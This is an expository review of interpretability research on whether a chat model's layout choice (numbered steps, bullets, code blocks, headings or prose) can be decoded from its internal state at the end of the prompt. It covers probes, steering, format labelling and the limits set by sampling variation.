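# Can a language model's choice of list, code block, heading or prose be read before it starts to answer?

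## How a chat model starts an answer, and what a probe reads

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. Tokens are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and line breaks. A chat model is a language model with further training on requests and replies. Its replies have a layout, or output format, such as a bulleted list, numbered steps, a table, a code block, sections under headings, or plain prose. Many requests can be answered well in more than one layout. For example, a reply to "How do I descale a kettle?" could be six numbered steps or two paragraphs.

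Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such networks, can inspect a model's internal numbers at any point in a run, including after the network has processed the whole prompt but before it has started the reply. From the numbers at that point, they may already be able to tell whether the kettle answer will have steps. It is a separate question whether the model has by then committed to steps, meaning that the choice is already in force and will last.

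### From the question to the last prompt token

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses the question "What is the capital of France?" to show what further training adds to a base model, whose only training is to continue text. A base model might continue with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and then Italy. An instruction-tuned model, which has also trained on requests paired with answers, replies that the capital is Paris. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers, explains that a chat model still just continues a sequence of tokens.

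A chat template turns a conversation into one sequence and gives each message a role. The system role holds the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from a developer or operator. The user role holds the person's messages, and the assistant role holds the model's. If the kettle question is put into the template from Lambert's example with a one-line system prompt, the sequence begins with a start-of-turn marker, the word "system", the instructions and an end-of-turn marker. The question is wrapped the same way under the word "user". The sequence ends with another start-of-turn marker, the word "assistant" and a line break. This unfinished turn cues the model to reply. Hugging Face warns that without it, a model may continue writing the user's message.

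Chat templates differ in how they end the prompt, just before the model starts to write. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) list the endings for several model families in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, a study that predicts from a model's internal state whether it will solve a problem. Qwen2.5 prompts end in a line break, and GPT-OSS prompts in the word "assistant". DeepSeek-R1 prompts end in a marker that opens a stretch of reasoning, so the model writes its reasoning first and starts the visible answer, with its layout, only afterwards. Some templates have no assistant marker. The one for Mistral-7B-Instruct ends with the marker that closes the user's instruction.

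### Through the layers

Each token enters the network as a vector, a long row of numbers, and every layer revises that vector by adding to it. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes the result, the residual stream, as a running sum of everything the layers have contributed so far. The model that Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, examine has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer takes the vector h at one position and makes two additions:

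u = h + Attention(h, vectors at earlier positions)

h′ = u + MLP(u)

Attention moves information between positions, and only forwards: a token can draw on the tokens before it and never on those after it. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each position by itself. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score z(t) for every token t in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities:

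P(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(v)), with the sum running over all tokens v.

The prompt-end state is the vector at the last prompt token. Each layer has one, and the last layer's determines the probabilities of the first response token. For the kettle question, these might be 55% for "To", 30% for "Here" and 15% spread over all other tokens (the figures are invented). A sampling program draws one token and appends it to the sequence, then the network runs again for the next token.

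In a template like Qwen2.5's, the last token is the same line break after every question, so its vector starts out the same whether the question is about kettles or the French Revolution. Any later difference between the vectors for the two questions comes through attention to earlier tokens.

A plan for the whole answer need not sit in that last vector, even though it is the only one with access to the whole prompt. The model predicts the first response token from it, so the information that determines that token must reach it by the final layer. A vector from a middle layer may not hold all of that information, because later layers can still fetch more from other positions. Later tokens don't depend on the last prompt vector alone. When "Here" joins the sequence, it gets its own vector, which can attend directly to every prompt position, including the words "how do I", a line in the system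 prompt asking for brevity, and the end-of-turn markers. Information that favours numbered steps could sit at any of these positions, or the network could work out the layout afresh when a list marker is due.

Failing to find something in a model's internal state at the end of the prompt is weak evidence that the model lacks it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looks for internal signs that a model is processing a test rather than a real request, by default at the last token of the templated prompt. In five of six models, the signal was strongest in the middle-to-late layers. In Nemotron3-49B, it separated tests from real requests only in the first few layers and was near chance after that, so the paper also reports a reading averaged over all prompt tokens for that model.

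### The tokens that make a layout

Chat models write layout in markdown, which uses ordinary characters to mark structure. The chat window turns these characters into lists and headings. A formatting token is a token that produces layout in this way. *CommonMark Spec* (MacFarlane, 2024) gives exact rules for most of the formats. Tables are an extension, and GitHub's *Organizing information with tables* describes a common form.

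| Format | What has to appear | A near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bulleted list | `-`, `+` or `*` at the start of a line, then a space | `-one` |
| Numbered steps | one to nine digits, then `.` or `)`, then a space | `2.two` |
| Heading | one to six `#` signs, then a space | `#hashtag` |
| Code block | a line that starts with at least three backticks or tildes | two backticks |
| Table | cells divided by pipes, with a row of hyphens under the header | the same rows with no blank line before them |

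Some formats can't be identified from their first characters, which makes it harder to tell at which token a model chose a format. An asterisk at the start of a line can open a bullet or a phrase in italics, depending on the next character. A first row of pipes becomes part of a table only if a row of hyphens follows.

Responses often start with none of these characters. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared the responses of five chat models from 2024 and found that they tended to open with different words. Claude often began with "here", and one ChatGPT response begins "Sure! Here's a simple guide to cooking a juicy salmon fillet". Given only the first token of a response, a classifier identified the right model about half the time, compared with 20% by guessing. The first word therefore depends a good deal on the model as well as on the question.

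In newer models, the first word of an answer can be nearly fixed. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, measured the probability of the likeliest first token on grade-school maths problems, skipping blank space and markers such as the one that opens a reasoning block. It averaged 65.3% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 97.4% in Qwen3.6-27B and 99.5% in the instruction-tuned Gemma4-31B. The token was typically an opener like "First", "Let" or "To". Other kinds of request may well give a wider spread. Where the figures do hold, the prompt-end state nearly determines the first word, but that word may reveal very little about the layout, since an opener like "Here" can lead into a table, a code block or a paragraph.

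The opener can still shape what follows it. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports what happens when the base model Olmo-3-7B has to begin its answers to 500 maths problems with "Okay" (after a full stop and a blank line). The median response grew from 740 tokens to 1,488. The share of responses with a line giving the answer fell from 43% to 25%, while accuracy rose from 41.5% to 76.9%. The experiment did not vary the layout, and a chat model answering everyday questions may behave differently from a base model solving maths problems. But the first word might affect format in a similar way. If "To" tends to lead to prose and "Here" to numbered steps, then the format depends on which word the model samples first, and its state at the end of the prompt contains only the odds of each format.

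### Probes and directions

A residual-stream vector means nothing to the eye. To find out whether it carries information about format, researchers train a probe: a small classifier that takes the vector as input and predicts a label, while the language model itself stays frozen. *How Much is Left?* (2026), which applies the technique to the length of responses, traces it back to Alain and Bengio (2017). For format, the procedure starts with a few thousand prompts. The researcher records the prompt-end state for each, lets the model answer, and labels the prompt with the format of the answer. For two labels, say numbered steps (y = 1) and prose (y = 0), the usual probe is logistic regression:

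p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

Here h is the prompt-end state at one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a single number, and p is the predicted probability of steps. Training picks the w and b that minimise the cross-entropy, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], summed over the training prompts. With six formats, each format gets its own weights and score, and the formula that turned token scores into probabilities also converts the format scores.

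The probe is deliberately linear because a weighted sum can work out little by itself. *How Much is Left?* argues that if such a probe succeeds, the information was already there in an accessible form. A more powerful probe might compute the format from raw traces of the question, so its success would be better evidence about the probe than about the language model.

A linear probe with many more weights than training examples can nearly always separate those examples perfectly, even if their labels have been shuffled at random. Kulumba and colleagues, for example, train French-versus-English probes on 30 sentence pairs, which make 60 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. To tell a real signal from this kind of fit, researchers have to test the probe on prompts it was not trained on, so they split their prompts into a training set and a test set. Lugoloobi and colleagues hold out a fifth of the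 data where a dataset has no split of its own. They also add a penalty on large weights, and they choose the layer, the strength of the penalty and the token position by cross-validation within the training data. If they used the test set to choose, a search over dozens of layers and several positions would turn up a good score somewhere by luck.

A simpler tool needs no fitting. Average the prompt-end states of the prompts that led to steps, average those that led to prose, and subtract:

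v = mean(h for steps) − mean(h for prose).

This difference of means, v, is a direction in the space of vectors, and the dot product v · h scores how far a new prompt with vector h lies towards the "steps" end. Matched pairs of prompts keep the topic from affecting the difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* builds its directions from only 16 pairs and tests them on four separate datasets. Logistic regression usually separates the classes better, because it can give less weight to numbers that vary a lot for unrelated reasons.

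Formats are rarely equally common, which makes plain accuracy a misleading score. Suppose that of 1,000 test prompts, 800 led to prose, 150 to lists and 50 to tables. A probe that always predicts "prose" is right 80% of the time without having learned anything. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of correct predictions within each format. The same probe scores 100%, 0% and 0%, which averages to 33%, the same as guessing among three formats. Much of the literature on two-way labels, including Lugoloobi and colleagues, instead reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Neither measure shows whether the probe has merely picked up the word "list" in the request, so an experiment also needs a baseline that uses only the text.

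Nor does a good score show that the network does anything with the information. *How Much is Left?* states the limit plainly, after Belinkov (2022): probe accuracy tells what one can decode, which may differ from what the model uses. Testing for use takes an intervention, and the commonest is steering. During a run, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream at some layer,

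h → h + αv,

and watches the output. At α = 0 the run is untouched; a positive α pushes towards steps and a negative one towards prose. *How Much is Left?* compares response lengths at each strength with the lengths at α = 0, prompt by prompt, and also counts the responses that run into a cutoff of 1,024 tokens. The second count is a useful guard, since a runaway response would otherwise pass for one that the steering had merely lengthened.

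### Why format suits the question of planning

Claims that language models plan ahead are hard to test, because there is no agreed way to describe a plan for an answer's content. The best-known example involves a single word: Lindsey and colleagues (2025), cited in *How Much is Left?*, traced a model's computations and found that it chose a rhyme word before writing the line that ends with it. Format covers much more of an answer than one word, and a program can check it. Sun and colleagues replaced all the text in their responses with a placeholder and kept only six markdown elements, including headers, bullet points and code blocks. A classifier given only this formatting still identified the right chat model 73.1% of the time. Labelling the format of thousands of responses therefore takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to judge what the model was planning.

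The delay before the first formatting token is also useful for testing a probe. If the kettle answer opens with "Here are the steps to follow:", the first list marker is several tokens away, so a probe that predicts it from the prompt-end state has found more than the next token. If the answer starts with "1", the prompt-end state already has to make that token likely, and a probe that predicts numbered steps may only be reading off the next token.

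## What counts as a format, and what counts as commitment to it

Researchers train and test a probe on labelled answers, so they first have to decide what format each answer has. This is easy for an answer with six numbered lines and nothing else. It is harder if the kettle answer has a heading, "What you need", over three bullets, and a second heading, "What to do", over six numbered steps. That answer could count as headed sections, a bulleted list or numbered steps, and the result of a study may depend on which label the researcher picks.

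### Labelling by rule and by model

Researchers label an answer's format with either a rule-based checker, a short program that searches the text for patterns such as list markers, or a model judge, a second language model that reads the answer and reports its format. Many published examples of both come from tests of instruction following, which check whether a model used a format it was told to use. With small changes, both methods can also label answers to people who didn't ask for a particular format.

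Rules always give the same verdict on the same text, but small details can make that verdict wrong. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023), an early benchmark of instructions that a program can verify, therefore scored responses in two ways. The strict score used the raw text, while the loose score also accepted responses that passed after the program removed common markdown, especially asterisks. According to the paper, the loose score rejects fewer correct responses but probably accepts some wrong ones. Removing markdown would cause errors in format labels, because an asterisk at the start of a line may be the bullet that the rule is meant to detect.

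Such rules sometimes go wrong. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gives models up to twelve constraints at a time, such as an exact number of bullets or sentences. In an audit of 30 of the checkers, 10.2% of 55,962 reported failures were disputed. Nearly two thirds of the disputed cases came from notes that models had added to their answers, which has little to do with layout. Most of the rest involved layout. For example, a checker that counted sentences treated the full stop in "1." as the end of a sentence. The checkers for the formats themselves were much more reliable. The table checker had no disputed cases, and the checkers for bullets and code blocks had 124, all of them answers that used asterisks instead of the required hyphens or indented code instead of fenced code. These answers break an instruction, but a study of free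 answers should still count them as bullets and code.

A rule can also define a format badly. In *CCTU* (2026), a tool-use benchmark, a language model wrote the code that checked for markdown, and the code passed an answer only if it had a heading, a list and emphasised text. Human annotators changed it so that any one of the three was enough.

Model judges can handle irregular text, but they need careful instructions too. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) used Gemma 3 27B to check whether translations kept the layout of their originals. The prompt included a statement in bold that plain text is not a heading. Some verdicts were still wrong, but the model's count of faulty translations was reliable enough for the paper's purposes.

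A probe needs the right label for each prompt, not just a reliable total. If a tenth of the test labels are wrong at random, a perfect probe will score only 90%. Errors that follow a pattern are worse, because the probe can learn them. If a judge labels every short first line as a heading, a probe trained on those labels will learn to predict short first lines.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReFormBench*, used two models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to judge whether answers met formatting requirements. The two judges agreed on 87.67% of 150,000 judgements, ranging from 81% on answers by Qwen3.5-9B to 92% on those by Kimi K3. The researchers reviewed 6,654 of the disagreements by hand and sided with GPT-5.4 Mini in 94% of them. They did not review the cases where the judges agreed, so any mistakes both judges made are still in the data.

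Vasileva avoids judges for the main scoring because a judge may also lose track of many constraints at once, which is the weakness under test. This objection is weaker when the judge answers only one question about layout. Still, rules seem the better starting point for lists, tables, code blocks and headings, because their marks have exact definitions. A judge is more useful for features without marks and for checking a sample of the rule-based labels.

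### One label or several

Giving each answer a single label is simple, but the result depends heavily on how the researcher draws the categories. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, sorted about 7,500 answers by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to grade-school maths problems into five groups. The prompt asked the model to think step by step but set no format. In 64.5% of the answers the model marked its steps "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on. Another 11.2% had paragraphs with blank lines between them, 9.2% had separate lines, 8.9% were a single block, and only 6.2% were numbered lists. A reader would see numbered steps in the "Step 1:" answers too, but the CommonMark rules treat a line that begins with "Step 1:" as ordinary text, so a checker that used only those rules could label nearly two thirds of the answers as prose.

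The alternative is to record every feature an answer has. Gao and colleagues catalogued 66 features from ten models' answers to 910 questions without format instructions. The 9,100 answers had 91,332 features in total, about ten each. Some are visible formats, such as nested lists and tables, and others concern how the content is organised, such as giving the main conclusion first. With labels like these, a researcher can train a separate yes-or-no probe for each feature. Answers don't have to be assigned a single format, but rare features provide few examples to train on, and the labels don't show which format dominates.

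Giving each answer a single label requires a rule for mixed answers. The kettle answer with two headings, three bullets and six numbered steps counts as headed sections if the label is based on the first mark or the outermost structure, and as numbered steps if it is based on the most frequent mark. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) test models on conflicting format instructions. They compare the number of bullet lines with the number of numbered lines, but count bullets nested under numbered headings as numbered. They revised 19 of their 41 checkers after inspecting the labels, so a first draft of such rules is unlikely to be good enough.

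An answer that says "first, second, third" without list marks is ordered, but its layout is prose. Gao and colleagues treat "numbered enumeration" and "steps and processes" as separate features, and leave general enumeration within a sentence out of their catalogue. They can therefore record the order of such an answer without calling it a numbered list.

Under CommonMark, a single item can form a list, so a paragraph that begins with "1984." and a space is also a list. Requiring at least two items excludes most of these accidental lists. Balp-Straffon and colleagues use this minimum for numbered sections.

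Code inside a tutorial causes a different problem. A guide to installing a program may have eight numbered steps, three of which include a block of commands. If the commands run to many lines, a rule that counts lines will label the whole guide as code. Code can also be mistaken for other formats. For example, a Python comment starts with a hash sign, so it looks like a heading. The checker should therefore set aside the contents of code blocks before it looks for other formats, and record separately that the answer contains code.

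Finally, a model may attempt a format and get it wrong. Gao and colleagues describe a comparison with named columns and rows that was not a valid table because it lacked the row of hyphens under the header. It makes sense to count this as a table when studying what a model chooses, because the model clearly chose that format despite the syntax error.

### Order without step markers

If ordered content usually comes with numbers, a probe that appears to predict numbered steps may be detecting the order of the content instead. An experiment by Sun, Dong and colleagues helps to separate the two. They told the model to begin each step with "Step" and a number, and recorded its activations at the token just before each marker. For each step number, they trained a probe to tell that position from all the others. They then applied the probes, without retraining, to the answers for which they had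 set no format. Where an answer had no "Step" markers, they used the activations at other boundaries, such as paragraph breaks, the ends of sentences or list numbers.

The probes still worked, although the activations differed a good deal between the two sets of answers, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.41 (identical directions score 1). At the best layer for each, accuracy was 0.93 for the first step, 0.83 to 0.88 for the second to fifth, and 0.92 for the final answer. It was at least 0.84 for every step when the researchers left out all answers with "Step" markers. Probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.59.

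Some of these figures are less impressive than they look. The answers averaged four or five steps plus a final answer, so always answering "no" to "is this step 3?" would be right about four times in five. The shuffled-label control does not reveal this, because training weighted both classes equally, which stops a probe that has learned nothing from predicting "no" every time. The results for the first step and the final answer are therefore the most convincing.

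These readings also come from partway through answers and concern the model's position in a solution, so they are not direct evidence about layout at the end of the prompt. They do give a reason to doubt that a probe trained only on numbered procedures and unnumbered explanations detects format. A better set of answers would also include procedures written in prose and numbered lists with no natural order, such as five European capitals. A probe for format should distinguish numbered from unnumbered answers within each kind of content.

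### Four premises

With the labels settled, the claim that a model has committed to a format before it writes comes down to four premises:

1. A probe can decode the format from the prompt-end state.
2. The probe does better than a text baseline, meaning a predictor that has only the prompt's words or known properties.
3. The prompt-end state causes the format.
4. The choice persists once writing begins.

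They need separate evidence, because each can fail while the ones above it hold. Invented cases make this easier to see.

Decoding the layout from the prompt-end state fails if the model works out the layout only while answering. A model asked which of a company's products contain nuts might write a list if there are several and a sentence if there is one. If it goes through the products only after it has started to answer, the prompt-end state may contain no sign of the layout.

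Decoding can also succeed just by picking up the prompt's wording. Suppose half the prompts in a dataset contain the words "step by step" and get numbered steps, while the other half contain "in a paragraph" and get prose. A probe may be right nearly every time, but so will a program that searches for those words. The prompt-end state could contain a trace of the wording whether or not the model has chosen a format. Whether a probe beats a text baseline always depends on the baseline, since everything in the prompt-end state comes from the prompt. A text predictor that included a copy of the model could match any probe. Beating a baseline therefore shows only that the state makes available something that particular baseline could not extract from the text.

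Even then, the model may not use the information to choose a layout. A user who writes "My kettle is full of limescale" is asking for a procedure without any of the usual words. The model's state at the end of the prompt might encode this, and a probe could then predict numbered steps where a word search fails. But the model may choose the layout later, from the user's message itself. In that case, a researcher could erase the information at the last prompt token and the answer would still have steps. Good prediction is a poor guide to causes in real models too. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that the direction that best separated two outcomes was weak for steering.

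Suppose the state does cause the format, so that changing it switches the first word from "Here" to "To" and the answer from numbered steps to prose. The researcher then leaves the state alone and only replaces "Here" with "To". If the model continues in prose, the choice did not last beyond one token, and the text already written determined the rest. A lasting choice would lead to numbered steps after either word, for instance with "To descale a kettle, follow these steps:".

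### The resampling ceiling

Commitment also requires that one format be likely. With sampling, the same prompt can produce a list on one run and prose on the next, which limits how accurately any probe can predict the format before the answer starts.

Let p(f | x) be the probability that the model answers prompt x in format f. A predictor that has only the prompt must name one format for it, and the chance that it is right is the probability of that format. This can't exceed the largest of the format probabilities. Averaging over N prompts gives the resampling ceiling:

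C = (1/N) Σ max p(f | xᵢ), with the maximum taken over formats f for each prompt xᵢ.

A predictor that always predicts the most likely format for each prompt has a plain accuracy of exactly C, the highest possible. Balanced accuracy and AUROC have their own limits.

As an invented example, suppose a researcher samples 20 answers to one prompt and gets 14 numbered lists, 4 answers under headings and 2 in prose. The estimated probabilities are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, so the ceiling for this prompt is 0.70. The spread can also be expressed as entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

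H = −(0.70 log₂ 0.70 + 0.20 log₂ 0.20 + 0.10 log₂ 0.10) ≈ 1.16 bits.

Entropy is zero when every answer has the same format and 1.58 bits when three formats are equally common. If the formats instead make up 70%, 20% and 10% of answers, a probe that outputs probabilities can do no better than predict those percentages, which gives an average cross-entropy of 1.16 bits.

We can add two more invented prompts, one that always gets a code block and one that gets bullets half the time and prose the other half. Their ceilings are 1.00 and 0.50, and the average over the three prompts is 0.73. A probe with 70% accuracy is therefore close to the highest possible accuracy on this set, but it would be far below it on prompts with a ceiling of 1.00.

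*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) uses the same idea to measure the consistency of data analysis by language models. It runs each configuration ten times and reports the share of runs that match the most common output. But with few samples, this share is too high on average. If two formats are equally likely, the true ceiling is 0.50, but the estimate averages 0.75 with two samples and still 0.59 with 20. With one sample it is always 1.00. Gao and colleagues collected one free answer per model and question, and they note that their data therefore cannot show how often a format would recur. One can correct the upward bias by picking each prompt's most common format from half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half, though the resulting estimate is slightly low on average.

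### Why samples of one prompt differ

To draw a token, a sampling program can add a random number g(t) to the logarithm of each token's probability and take the token with the largest total:

next token = the t that maximises log P(t) + g(t).

The random numbers come from a fixed Gumbel distribution and do not depend on the prompt or the network. Two runs on the same prompt have the same prompt-end state and the same probabilities for the first token, and differ only in their random numbers. A probe that reads only that state has to make the same prediction for both runs, so if one becomes a list and the other becomes prose, it will be wrong about one of them.

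De Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, measured how much these draws affect style. They had Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model, answer 20 questions that each asked for five items, and repeated this 100 times. Another model labelled the answers. Under ordinary sampling, answers to two randomly chosen questions matched on the use of bullets with probability 0.75 and on the use of numbered bullets with probability 0.82. On 20 coding questions, answers matched on whether they included a code snippet with probability 0.71.

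If a share p of all answers has a feature, the probability that two randomly chosen answers match on it is p² + (1 − p)². A value of 0.75 corresponds to a split of about 85% to 15%, and 0.82 to a split of 90% to 10%. These splits pool all the questions, so they mix differences between questions with differences between samples. They still give a lower bound on the best achievable prediction accuracy. Always guessing the majority would be right about bullets 85% of the time, and knowing the question can't reduce the best achievable accuracy.

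When the researchers used the same set of random numbers for every question in a round, the probability of a match rose to 0.82 for bullets, 0.87 for numbered bullets and 0.81 for code snippets, so the random draws must account for some of the variation in layout. The model was an older base model, and the size of the effect may differ in newer chat models, which often start their answers in nearly fixed ways.

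Greedy decoding (temperature zero) always takes the most likely token. The prompt then fixes the whole answer, including its format, so the ceiling rises to 1.00. A linear probe may still fall well short of that if the model determines the format only as it writes.

Temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated prompts exactly and found distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with GPT-4o-mini and 9% with Llama 3.1 8B. One cause, according to De Mijolla and colleagues, is that several tokens can tie for the highest probability at limited numerical precision. The layout probably varies less than the wording, since two answers can differ by a few words and both be lists.

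Greedy decoding also doesn't show how close the choice between formats was. Suppose "Here" has a probability of 51% and leads to numbered steps, while "To" has 49% and leads to prose. Greedy decoding gives numbered steps every time, and a probe could learn to predict them perfectly, although ordinary sampling would give prose in almost half of the answers. A study that labels greedy answers should therefore also sample several answers to each prompt, to distinguish a strong preference from a near tie.

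## What can be decoded before the first word

No published experiment seems to test the first premise directly. A direct test would train a probe to predict the layout of a chat model's answers to requests that leave the layout open, such as the kettle question. Researchers have used probes to predict other properties of an answer, such as whether it will obey a formatting instruction, how many steps or tokens it will have, and whether it will be a tool call. These results apply to layout only to the extent that it works the same way.

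### Obeying a formatting instruction

Ashok and May (2025) ran the closest experiment, in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*. They told a language model to answer questions in exactly three bullet points, or in JSON (a notation for structured data) with certain fields. They then used a linear probe to predict, from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, whether the answer would comply. In most of their experiments, the model was Llama 3.1 8B and the state came from layer 18 of 32.

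The probe made a prediction only when its confidence was above a threshold. To set the threshold, Ashok and May looked for the lowest value at which at least 90% of the remaining predictions on a validation set were right. For JSON, the probe's predictions on new prompts were right at least 84% of the time, but it made them for few prompts (the paper gives "over 8%" for two of the three datasets) and for none in the third dataset. Bullet points were easier to predict. How impressive these figures are depends on how often the model complied.

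This differs from decoding a free choice of layout, because the instruction names the format and the probe only predicts whether the model will comply. The non-compliance label also covers both paragraphs and lists with the wrong number of bullets, so a probe that predicts non-compliance may be predicting a miscount.

### The number of steps

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, tried to predict six attributes of a response, each on two datasets.

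| Attribute | What the model had to do | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | Follow everyday instructions | UltraChat, AlpacaEval |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem, starting with "Step 1:" | GSM8K, MATH |
| Character choice | Continue a story with a sentence that introduces an animal | TinyStories, ROCStories |
| Multiple-choice answer | Explain briefly, then choose an option | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA |
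| Answer confidence, meaning whether the answer is correct | Analyse a hard question, then choose an option | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge |
| Factual consistency, meaning whether the verdict is correct | Discuss a statement, then support it or express doubt | CREAK, FEVER |

They call the first two attributes structural. The models were four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base versions, all with greedy decoding. Each probe was a small neural network with one hidden layer:

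output = W₂ · max(0, W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the vector from one layer of the language model, and W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ are the probe's learned parameters. Dong and colleagues split each dataset 60:20:20 into training, validation and test sets, and searched over the model's layers and over probe hidden-layer sizes from 1 to 1,024 units. Success with a nonlinear probe is weaker evidence than success with a linear one, but these probes needed little of their extra capacity. Performance levelled off at about 16 hidden units for the structural attributes, 32 for the choice of animal or option, and 8 for the two attributes that concern correctness.

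In the instruction-tuned models, the predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones (the base models did worse), and the probes beat guessing on the other four attributes. The probes also kept some of their accuracy when Dong and colleagues trained them on one dataset and tested them on another, for example training on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and testing on the competition problems of MATH. This means the probes had learned more than the quirks of one dataset.

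The step count is the closest of the six to layout, but the prompt fixed the layout by telling the model to start with "Step 1:". The probe predicted only how many steps would follow, and much of that may be predictable from the difficulty of the problem.

According to the paper's appendix, Dong and colleagues trained the probes on vectors from partway through answers as well as from the end of the prompt. They created these extra examples by cutting responses off shortly before the end or before the key word and recording the vector at the cut. If the test sets contained the same mixture, some of the success in predicting length and steps may come from places where the answer was nearly over.

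Dong and colleagues require that the first token of a response not determine the attribute. For instance, they drop stories that name the animal in the first two words. Applied to layout, this rule would exclude code answers that start with three backticks and headed answers that start with a hash sign, but it would keep a code block that follows "Here is a script that does this:". The rule makes sense in a study of planning, but it may remove the answers in which the format was most firmly settled. It would be better to keep those answers and report their scores separately.

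Of the other attributes, the multiple-choice answer needs the most caution. In one CommonsenseQA question, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and one option is "populated areas". A probe could get this right because the wording links the question to the option, or because the model has already worked out the answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) uses problems in which every candidate answer appears once, in the same role and at a random place, so the surface of the text gives no clue. At the end of the prompt, before the models wrote out their reasoning and answered, a probe scored 0.178, where chance was about 0.180. The answers to these problems may be harder to work out in advance, but the result shows that a final answer isn't always decodable from the prompt-end state.

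### The length of the answer

*How Much is Left?* gives a cleaner test of length. One of its probes, a linear one trained only on the model's states at the end of the prompt, predicts the total number of tokens in the response. In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, this probe had a smaller average error than always guessing the dataset's median length. On the five natural-language datasets, its error was 0.57 to 0.88 times that of the median guess.

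The most lopsided result came from a task in which the prompt asks Llama 3.1 8B to count down from a given number. The probe was off by 5 tokens on average and the constant by 150. Here the prompt states how long the answer will be, so the probe only has to recover a number that anyone could read. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, *How Much is Left?* therefore adds predictors that see only the text:

| Predictor | Average error, in tokens |
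|---|---|
| The same guess for every problem | 58.7 |
| Length of the prompt | 52.4 |
| Words in the prompt | 52.0 |
| Length and words together | 50.5 |
| Linear probe on the prompt-end state | 42.3 |

The text predictors are linear regressions with a penalty on large weights, and the word counts give more weight to words that are rare across prompts. Compared with a constant guess, length and word counts together reduce the error by 8.2 tokens, and the probe reduces it by 16.4. The text predictors thus achieve half of the probe's improvement without using anything inside the model. The other half is better evidence of something internal, although a stronger text predictor might recover some of that too.

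Length prediction also has a resampling ceiling, because sampled answers to the same problem differ in length. To measure it, the researchers drew ten new answers to each problem and compared the length of each with the median of the other nine. The average difference was 34.8 tokens. The probe closes 69% of the gap between the constant guess's error and this figure, and the text predictor closes 34%.

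The paper leaves out answers that had not finished after 1,024 tokens. This excludes fewer than 1% of the GSM8K answers but about a third of those on OpenThoughts-1k, a dataset with long reasoning, so the OpenThoughts-1k results cover only the shorter answers.

Length is a poor proxy for format, since a 200-token answer could be a list or two paragraphs. But the two are probably related, so a probe that seems to predict lists may instead be predicting long answers. An experiment could rule this out by comparing lists and prose of similar length.

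Asking a model about its upcoming answer is less reliable than using a probe. When Dong and colleagues asked models to estimate the length of their own answers, the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths. Most instruction-tuned models did only slightly better, and far worse than the probes. A model's prediction that it will write a table may be equally unreliable.

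### Calling a tool or answering in words

Many chat models can call tools, which are outside programs such as calculators and search engines, by writing a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and inputs, often in JSON. A model that has tools available must either write such a call or reply in ordinary language. Among existing experiments, those on this decision come closest to testing a choice of output form, because there are two options, the prompt often leaves the choice to the model, and a program can tell which one the model took. However, a tool call triggers an action, whereas a bulleted list and a paragraph can convey the same content.

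The easiest case is a model that answers straight away. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave two Qwen3 and two Llama models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. They trained linear probes at every layer and each of the last 20 tokens of the query to predict whether the model would call the tool. They scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction, and isn't inflated when one outcome is much more common. In nearly every model, the score was 0.4 or higher across many layers and positions.

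Some of this success is almost guaranteed. In Qwen models, a single special token opens a tool call, so a linear probe on the last layer only has to predict the next token. The same is true of a code answer that begins with backticks. Probes on middle layers and earlier tokens are more informative, because more computation remains before the network produces the first token.

Reasoning models are a harder test because they may write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before they call a tool or reply. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B just before the first reasoning token. They labelled each example by what the model eventually did and trained linear probes with five-fold cross-validation. They tested both models on two benchmarks, When2Call and a set drawn from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard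 (BFCL). The best layer's AUROC was above 0.95 in three of the four pairings of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. Activations at the end of the prompt can therefore predict the form of an output that begins much later, which a probe could not do by predicting only the next token.

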